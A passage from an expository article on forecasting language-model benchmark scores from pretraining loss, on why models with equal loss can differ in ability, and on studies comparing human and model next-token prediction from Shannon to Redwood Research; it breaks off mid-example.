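An average score across tasks is easier to forecast than the score on a single task because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each typically off by eight points, and the errors were independent, the average would typically be off by 8/√17, or about two points.

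The 17 tasks were also relatively favourable for forecasting. Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten or more points above chance, which excluded tasks that small models couldn't do. This selection made little difference to the predicted average, whose error was still below 3% over the full set of 46 tasks.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at the same 46 tasks one by one and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or rose suddenly in an S shape.

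The 39% depends on the tests and on the models, none of which had more than 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the irregular tasks might have looked regular with larger models or longer tests. Two of the 46 tests have only 32 questions, so the score of a model with an even chance on every question would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Meta's use of a sigmoid suggests that developers can also forecast a sudden rise once some models' scores have started to climb. Still, most of these are well-known tests that developers use, and the result shows that forecasters can't assume a smooth trend on a new task without checking.

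Lourie and colleagues also compared these models with a second set from the DataDecide project on ten shared tasks. The trends clearly differed between the two sets on three of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models seemed to show no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

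A developer who uses loss to choose between two training datasets could reach opposite conclusions depending on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

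### Probability on the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

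To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. This logarithm is closely related to scale. The evaluator then converts it into a probability, compares that with the probabilities of the other listed options, and records only whether the correct option came top. Each step weakens the relationship with scale.

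Much of the difficulty in forecasting scores from loss comes from comparing the correct answer with the other options, because the score then depends on how the model divides its probability among particular wrong answers. The invented example below shows two models answering the same question.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
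| Smaller | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Right |
| Larger | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer than the smaller one, 0.87 nats compared with 0.92, but it gets the question wrong. It gives less probability to two of the wrong options, and most of that probability has moved to the third, which it chooses. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answer could therefore fail to predict that the larger model gets the question wrong.

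To predict accuracy, a developer would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option. As models improve, a plausible wrong option can become more probable for a while. This problem is specific to tests that compare a fixed list of options, so it doesn't explain failures on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

### Noise between checkpoints

A model's score can also change from one checkpoint to the next with little change in its overall quality. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating in every task category except machine translation. The models often got a question right at one checkpoint, wrong at the next and right again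 later.

Scores kept fluctuating until the end of training. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The average over all categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, which is another reason averages are easier to forecast. Larger models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones.

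Suppose a developer forecasts a multiple-choice score of 54% and the final checkpoint scores 51%. If scores vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the forecast may have been right about the model's typical performance, and training may have ended when the score happened to be low. The same noise affects the small models' scores and therefore the curve the developer fits to them.

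Nishida and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the parameters of up to 20 consecutive checkpoints, which also raised most scores slightly. Taking a majority vote among the checkpoints' answers had a similar effect on multiple-choice tests but took more compute, because every checkpoint had to answer each question. Neither method requires changing how the model is trained. Both make the scores being forecast steadier, but they can't correct a forecast that uses a curve with the wrong shape.

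### Later remedies

One response to these problems is to forecast the loss on correct answers without converting it into accuracy. This avoids the steep part of the sigmoid and the effect of the wrong options. It is also the part of Meta's forecast that extrapolated to 3,800 times the compute of the small models, though on only one benchmark. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this approach needs a closed set of answers and does not establish whether the loss on them reflects the performance people care about. For example, there may be thousands of correct ways to write a program, and a model can write a correct program while giving a low probability to the one in the answer key.

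Other researchers fit scores directly to compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when other conditions are held fixed. A direct fit extrapolates only one curve, so an error in predicted loss can't carry over into the score. OpenAI used this method to forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models, extrapolating to about a thousand times their compute.

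However, the forecast fails if the developer changes the training data or the balance between model size and data. *Prescriptive Scaling* also notes that post-training can shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. General loss does reflect some improvements in pretraining.

A third group of researchers has tried to improve the small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws fitted to very small models often fail because the models haven't been tuned well enough. The researchers varied the hyperparameters (settings such as how much each training step changes the parameters) in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, the scaling law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

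Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Gadre and colleagues also began with a large search, over 435 small models, which may help explain why their loss forecasts were so accurate.

The largest model in the 2026 experiments had 268 million parameters, only eight times as many as the largest model used to fit the law, and the researchers tested its loss rather than its benchmark scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends using small models mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows, because small errors compound when a developer extrapolates loss.

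*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on checkpoints of public models to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. This method doesn't assume that scores follow a particular formula. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss. The network also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

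This is a substantial improvement, and it suggests that the average loss discards information that would help predict scores. But the method requires the model's earlier scores, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to start one.

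## Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

When models of different sizes fell on a single curve of score against loss, the models in each family had trained on the same text. Models from different developers rarely train on the same text, and they also differ in training settings and in what developers do to them after pretraining. Any of these differences can cause two models with the same loss to differ in ability.

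Models with equal loss can differ in ability partly because loss is an average. Suppose a test text is half computer code and half fiction. A model with a loss of 1.0 on the code and 3.0 on the fiction averages 2.0 nats per token, and so does a model with losses of 1.4 and 2.6. The first model is probably better at programming, even though the averages are the same.

### Training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what determines the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They changed one feature of training at a time, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. The analysis covered more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from public models. The curves generally had this form:

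test loss = K × (L − E₁)^κ + E₂

L is the loss on general text, E₁ is the floor for that text, and E₂ is the floor for the test answers. K and κ are fitted constants. The form follows from ordinary scaling laws. If the reducible loss on general text falls as compute to the power −a, and the reducible loss on the test falls as compute to the power −b, then eliminating compute gives a power law relating the two losses, with κ = b/a. If κ is 2, halving the reducible loss on general text cuts the reducible loss on the test to a quarter.

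Changing the model's size, context length or learning rate had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network with a very different design, usually moved it only slightly. Changing the training text moved it much further. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a large and varied public text collection, changed the curve slightly.

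The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material. The last three columns give the loss on correct answers.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five general texts | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five tests |
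|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but their average test losses are 4.04 for FineWeb-Edu and 4.78 for C4. The Pile models have the lowest loss on general text, yet they do worse than the FineWeb-Edu models on both tests shown.

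Most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions where losses are unstable. The MMLU loss was 2.24 for one model trained on FineWeb-Edu and 3.52 for a slightly smaller Llama model trained on the same text. Both are far below the C4 model's 5.33, so instability can't explain the whole gap. The C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag, which tests everyday descriptions, so each dataset seems to suit different questions.

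Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text give similar but not identical results. When both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, the Mamba model has a slightly higher loss on general text, but its test loss is 0.16 nats lower.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy, and that loss does not always predict accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. They also tried only a narrow range of training settings, and they cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which an unusual method, making the network deeper in stages during training, changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

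### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues generalized this result in *Small-Scale Experiments* to a principle they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity, and therefore the same loss.

On this view, the training data determines how ability varies with loss on each task, which can be drawn as a curve. A model's loss gives its position on the curve, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it. The curve doesn't have to be smooth or even rise steadily. Two models with equal loss should get similar scores even on a task whose scores nobody could have predicted, so this view is compatible with the finding that many benchmarks scale irregularly.

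Pretraining loss is mainly useful for comparing model designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, placed either before or after each block's main computation. The models had 4 million to 134 million parameters. On tests such as ARC-Easy, both designs had the same relationship between loss and accuracy, so a developer can choose between them on loss alone. Over the range tested, models with the layers before the computation needed less compute to reach a given loss.

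The condition about data rules out one of the most useful comparisons, which is between training texts. The text that gives the lower loss may not produce the more able model. Lourie and colleagues therefore restrict their method to research that changes the model but not the data. They also recommend checking the correspondence between loss and ability each time, since testing a model on a few tasks takes much less compute than pretraining it.

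The evidence that loss predicts accuracy comes from small models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with a few million parameters score close to chance on hard questions, so their similar scores on those questions are weak evidence. Lourie and colleagues conclude that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stays fixed. That claim is too strong if capability includes what a model can learn from further training, because several experiments have found that models trained on the same data differ in this ability.

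### Equal predictions from different networks

A network's loss depends only on the probabilities it produces, and very different parameters can produce the same probabilities. Because further training starts from the parameters, two networks with equal loss can respond to it differently.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined this with models that fill in a hidden word in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. They generated the training text themselves, some of it from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. For the grammar, it was 3.196 nats.

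To test what the networks had learned about sentence structure, they then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. The classifier had to identify the grammatical category at a particular position in the sentence's structure, which the text doesn't state. Tasks A and B used different positions.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
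|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The ordinary model and the one designed to transfer badly had the same architecture and 235 million parameters each. Their losses differed by 0.002 nats, but their accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points. The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities, has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. Ordinary training therefore gave the network useful internal structure that perfect prediction doesn't require.

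Liu and colleagues found that larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the text. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that training favours flat solutions, in which small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Even at the lowest possible loss, individual examples keep changing the parameters, because text is never fully predictable. Under some assumptions about the network, they prove that these changes gradually move the parameters towards flatter solutions with the same loss. A larger network has more possible solutions, including flatter ones. In a third grammar task, the loss curved less than half as sharply around the ordinary model's solution as around that of the model designed to transfer badly. The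 ordinary model's accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 50.2% for the other model.

These differences were clearest when the models were close to the lowest achievable loss, which is much easier to reach on simple generated text than on real text. That may be why models of different sizes fell on a single curve in studies of ordinary language models but not here. The result matters more for future models, because as reducible loss shrinks, models can differ less in loss.

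Flatness may not be the right explanation in other fields. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on strings of symbols that represent molecules, then tested them on 36 tasks of predicting chemical properties. The loss fell throughout training, but performance after fine-tuning levelled off early. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear classifiers on the frozen network tended to do worse at checkpoints with lower loss.

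Increasing the size of the chemical models usually improved performance, so whether a lower loss helped depended on how the researchers had achieved it. Measures of flatness didn't reliably predict performance either. Strings of molecules are much less varied than web pages, and the researchers trained these models on the same data four times, so the results are only weak evidence about general language models.

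### Weight decay and fine-tuning

Weight decay, a common training technique, produces a similar effect in ordinary language models. It shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step, in addition to the usual adjustment that lowers the loss. The fraction is the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0004, the usual setting of 0.1 shrinks each parameter by 0.004% per step, and a setting of 1.0 shrinks it by 0.04%.

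Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of between half a billion and 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Their paper, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, uses "plasticity" to mean the ability to learn from further training. The clearest case is a model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 tokens per parameter. The table shows its average accuracy on five tests of language and common sense before fine-tuning, and its ranking after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

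| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss rank higher, as expected from the perplexity-capability correspondence, but after fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss ranks last. The lowest and highest losses differ by 0.098 nats, which is more than the 0.074 nats gained from ten times the compute in the earlier Chinchilla example.

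With 20 tokens per parameter, the setting that gave the lowest pretraining loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, while the setting that gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning was always 1.0. The two settings were the same for the 4-billion-parameter model, but Han and colleagues tried only three settings on it. Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, so loss was a useful but imperfect guide.

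Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why weight decay might help. A linear classifier could more easily read a text's topic or tone from the internal representations of models trained with more weight decay. These models also fitted their training text less closely, which may have left them easier to change. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown which, if any, causes the improvement.

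The models compared at 140 tokens per parameter may also differ in ways other than weight decay, because the one with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the other two. The similar pattern in the smaller models makes this less worrying. A bigger uncertainty is whether the effect persists in the largest models, and under reinforcement learning, which the experiments didn't include. Han and colleagues expect that a much lower pretraining loss could outweigh the loss of plasticity in very large or heavily trained models.

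### Training small models for longer

Under the original Chinchilla constants, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.3 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The smaller model takes less compute to run, but it was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that such long training has a drawback that the loss doesn't measure. A heavily trained model becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so fine-tuning can do more damage to what the model has already learned. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining. The problem also arises when researchers perturb the parameters without fine-tuning, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any particular fine-tuning set.

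According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining. It may then be unavoidable, even if the developer limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The paper predicts that the problem will grow as developers try to make small models more capable, since many systems now reason at length, which makes every extra parameter more expensive to run.

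Equal-loss models of different sizes can still respond alike to fine-tuning, as they did in the experiments by Snell and colleagues. But those experiments used tasks such as exam questions, which draw heavily on knowledge from pretraining, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that differ greatly from pretraining, where the theory predicts the most damage.

### Coverage

Models with equal loss can also differ in how much they would gain from reinforcement learning. In a typical version, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If every attempt fails, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. The same limit applies to the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the best.

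*The Coverage Principle* (2025) holds that pretraining prepares a model for later training by giving good answers some minimum probability, a condition called coverage. The minimum depends on how many attempts the model gets. If each attempt has a 1/N chance of being correct, N independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

Cross-entropy tracks coverage poorly because it averages over all the answers. In an invented example, two models are tested on a large set of questions, each with one correct answer. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1%. Model B gives half of them a probability of 50% and the other half 0.02%.

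| Model | Average loss on the correct answer | Right on the first attempt | Right at least once in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.61 | 1% | 87% |
| B | 4.61 | 25% | 52% |

Models A and B have exactly the same loss. Model B looks far more able if each gets one attempt per question, but with 200 attempts, model A finds a correct answer to many more questions. Reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reward on most of the questions for model A, but on only about half for model B.

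A model with lower loss can even have worse coverage. If model B raised its probability on the easy half from 50% to 90%, its average loss would fall to 4.31, below model A's. It would still find a correct answer to only 52% of the questions with 200 attempts at each, because its probability on the hard half would be unchanged.

The example omits that learning to solve some problems can help a model with others, which makes coverage less fragile in practice. Reinforcement learning on the easy half could therefore raise the probability of correct answers on the hard half. Still, coverage is a better guide than loss to what later training can build on, and developers can measure it by sampling. Han and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 answers to each reasoning question and checked whether any was correct.

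### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

If a developer post-trains two copies of the same model in different ways, the copies have the same pretraining loss by definition, even if their abilities then differ.

The developer could measure the loss again after post-training, but it might have risen even though the model has improved. Suppose that in a collection of forum posts, 80% of people asked for the capital of Australia reply "Canberra" and 20% reply "Sydney". The best predictor of this text gives the two answers those probabilities, and its average loss on the reply is 0.50 nats. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might raise the probability of "Canberra" to 99% and lower that of "Sydney" to 1%. The model would then answer more accurately, but its average loss on the forum replies would rise to 0.93 nats, because it would give "Sydney" a probability of 1% when 20%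 of people reply "Sydney".

Much of the ability of current models also comes from reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of getting a long multiplication right if it answers immediately. If it can split the calculation into ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it reaches the right answer 82% of the time. A developer can therefore raise the model's success rate by letting it write more, without changing its parameters. The loss on text that states the answer immediately reflects only the 2%.

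Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives an idea of how much these methods have contributed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed four measures of progress:

- an index that combines many benchmarks
- the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

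The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best overall fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted the individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

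Epoch AI cautions that several changes happened at about the same time. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more compute to answer each question. The analysis didn't separate the effects of these changes. It also didn't measure pretraining loss, so better pretraining may have contributed too.

WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. This fits the idea that post-training drove much of the acceleration elsewhere, but it is not strong evidence, because the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may have been slower on tasks without such checks.

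Developers can also shift resources from pretraining to post-training. The same organisation estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because further post-training offered a better return at that point. A scaling law fitted to pretraining compute would not have predicted that GPT-5 would be more capable.

### When equal loss is good evidence

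Equal loss best indicates equal ability when two models have trained on the same text and are tested on the same held-out text, with loss measured in bits per byte if their tokenizers differ. Under these conditions, and with ordinary training settings, models with equal loss should perform similarly when prompted without further training, even if their sizes or designs differ. Some changes to the data, such as adding paraphrases as Qin and colleagues did, may also preserve this relationship. But a developer who switches to a different collection of text needs to compare loss with ability again.

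Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models and found that they lay close to a single line relating loss to benchmark scores, even though they had trained on different texts. The fit may have been close partly because the models covered a wide range of ability and the researchers compared scores in each subject with loss on related text. Large developers' training collections may also resemble one another more than C4 resembles a set of educational pages. Across developers, then, equal loss suggests roughly equal average scores before post-training. It is a much weaker guide to performance on any single task, where a difference in training text can matter more than a modest difference in loss.

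Models that the developer plans to fine-tune should also have had similar weight decay and a similar number of training tokens per parameter. A short fine-tuning trial is a more direct test, because it shows how each model responds to further training. For reinforcement learning, the developer should also sample many answers to hard questions, since two models that rarely succeed on the first attempt may differ greatly in how often they succeed at least once in 200 attempts.

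Pretraining loss is a fair basis for comparing finished systems only if they have had the same post-training and can use the same tools and the same amount of reasoning. Competing products seldom meet these conditions. Even if two companies published equal pretraining losses on the same text, one company's product could be much better at mathematics because it had more reinforcement learning or more time to work on each problem.

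## Comparing models with people at predicting text

The simplest way to express a model's loss in human terms is to measure how well people predict the same text and find the model that matches them. Comparing the losses of two models doesn't show how either compares with a person.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). His subjects were his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver. They read part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next character until they got it right, choosing among 27 characters (the 26 letters and the space). Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. Somebody who knew nothing about English would need log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character.

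The table uses invented results to show how these counts give an estimate. If a share q of the characters took a given number of guesses, that row adds −q × log₂ q to the estimate.

| Guesses needed | Share of characters | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.258 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.332 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.216 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.216 |
| Total | 100% | 1.022 |

The total is an upper bound on the entropy because no predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy, and a program that could copy the person's guesses could achieve this total. If it always gave the first guess a probability of 80%, the second 10%, and the third and fourth 5% each, its average loss would be 1.022 bits per character. The bound is loose because these probabilities never change, whereas a person is almost certain of the letter after a "q" and much less certain at the start of a word.

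Shannon also derived a lower bound, which Debowski (2018) writes as the sum of i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i, where qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses. In the example, this gives 0.5 bits. The proof assumes that the guesser always tries characters in the best possible order. People don't do this, so the lower bound is less reliable than the upper one. With about 100 characters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and he estimated the entropy at roughly one bit.

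### Betting on the next letter

The number of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, point out that for this reason Shannon's bounds generally won't converge on the true entropy, however much text people guess. They asked people to bet instead. A player divides all their money among the 27 characters, and the game pays 27 times the stake on the character that comes next.

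If the player puts a fraction b of their capital on the correct character, their capital is multiplied by 27b. After n characters, the starting capital of 1 has become S, and rearranging the product of these multiples gives:

average of −log₂ b = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S

The left side is the player's cross-entropy loss in bits per character, with stakes in place of probabilities. This is the same quantity that evaluators measure for a language model. A player does best in the long run by betting in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Betting badly only raises the loss, so the result is still an upper bound on the entropy.

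*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Cover and King's upper bound as 1.25 bits per character, on the same text Shannon used. At that rate, a player's capital grows about elevenfold with each character. Programs were well behind people at the time. A statistical model built in the early 1990s from 583 million words needed 1.75 bits per character on a different sample of English, and a note by Kontoyiannis from the same decade asked why people were so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy.

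### Barnett's forecast

In 2021, Matthew Barnett used these estimates to forecast when a language model would reach human level. He collected the best published results on eight language-modelling benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's loss over time, and extended the lines until they reached 0.6 bits per character, the lower end of Shannon's range. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. He concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, but warned that the extrapolation didn't represent his overall view.

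The dates ranged from November 2021 to November 2034. Two came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that researchers use in both a word version and a character version. The line for words reached the threshold in July 2024, and the line for characters reached it ten years later. If the method measured progress towards a fixed level of ability, these two dates should have been much closer.

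Barnett's choice of threshold is also questionable. At 5.6 characters per word, his figure for the Penn Treebank, Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity per word of about 10 to 155. GPT-3 had already reached 20.5. Barnett didn't count this as human-level performance, because understanding English doesn't make people good at guessing the next character. He set his threshold near the entropy instead, although he acknowledged that a model that reached the entropy would be superhuman.

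Barnett later gave up this approach because, under a scaling law with a floor, no finite amount of compute would reach a human level set at the floor. The problem doesn't show up with a straight line, which reaches the floor on a particular date and then continues below it. He concluded that human level must lie above the floor, and then looked for a principled way to decide how far above.

The 0.6-bit threshold would have been a poor marker in any case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is already below it on recent web pages, with a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, or about 0.48 bits per byte. But those pages are very different from a biography stripped of punctuation, and the model can use far more context than Shannon's readers had.

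### The Redwood experiments

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested people on the task that language models train on, which is predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Neither Shannon nor Cover and King had done this. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* used text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

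In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages and guessed the most likely next token at each point, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were Redwood staff and advisers or members of an online group, and Redwood paid them $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than all 60 people. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

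People's unfamiliarity with tokens explains part of the gap. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. This may be because people find word fragments hard to guess, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. The models had probably not just memorised the passages, since the GPT-Neo models scored almost the same on text from their training set as on held-out text.

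A first guess doesn't show how much probability a person gives to the other possibilities, so the second experiment tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Suppose a player thinks "dog" is the most likely next word, "cat" is half as likely and "horse" is a quarter as likely, and rules out everything else. The three ratios to "dog" add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player must be giving "dog" a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%. In general, if h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that actually came next:

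h(y) = 1 / Σ (h(x) / h(y)), summed over every token x in the vocabulary

This would still take about 50,000 comparisons for each prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore sampled the alternatives from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. These samples are mostly likely tokens, which account for most of the sum. To correct for the uneven sampling, they divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2-small gave to the sampled token, then averaged the results.

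Players saw two tokens, the real next token and a proposed alternative, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first of the two was real. A player who knew that a good model had proposed the alternative might answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing. The researchers designed the scoring so that players would do best by reporting their own relative probabilities for the two tokens. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons.

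*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), the forum post that first reported the work, found that people had a higher perplexity than every language model tested, even a two-layer toy model. The size of the gap is unreliable because the method assumes that everybody has the same probabilities in mind and heavily penalises people who are bad at expressing their confidence as a number. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. However, too few comparisons make any predictor's perplexity look too low. The human estimate was also higher than the perplexity of about 7 to 60 that Shannon's results imply for tokens of this length.

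The first experiment is better evidence because it needs none of these assumptions. After further analysis during peer review, Fabien Roger wrote in a comment on the post that the original results were slightly overstated, particularly for GPT-2-small, but he remained confident that the smallest models people use in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B, easily beat people.

### Have people had enough practice?

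Several commenters on the post objected that the comparison was unfair. Programs that beat people at Go are playing against opponents who have trained for years, whereas the people in this experiment had played for a few hours at most. One commenter argued that the brain may already predict words very well while reading, but that people can't turn those predictions into answers in an unfamiliar game.

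The seven practised players are only weak evidence against this, since five hours of practice is very little compared with a model's training on billions of tokens. Studies of reading offer a better test, because adults have practised reading for years. Readers' expectations about upcoming words affect how they read, so researchers have used language models' probabilities to explain reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that these explanations have become worse in the last few years as the models have become better at prediction. They argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can.

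Someone who trained for years might do much better than the players at Redwood. That possibility also makes it hard to set a human reference point on the loss scale, because the point would depend on the amount of practice, and no amount is obviously the right one.

### Better predictors that were worse writers

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo wrote much less coherently than people, and when Shlegeris and colleagues published their results, some people still outperformed language models on a competition mathematics benchmark. Yet models like these with about a billion parameters already predicted web text better than people did. A forecaster who had defined human-level AI as human-level loss would have concluded that these models had reached it.

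A person writing a coherent sentence needs to find only one good continuation, but a model predicting somebody else's sentence has to spread its probability over all the plausible continuations in the right proportions, including arbitrary choices between words. One player in the guessing game understood two sentences but still got a token wrong in each, expecting "deserved" where the author had written "earned" and "drive" where the author had written "dedication".

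To see how this affects the average, suppose nine in ten tokens depend mostly on wording and one in ten depends on following the argument.

| Predictor | Loss on wording | Loss on the argument | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

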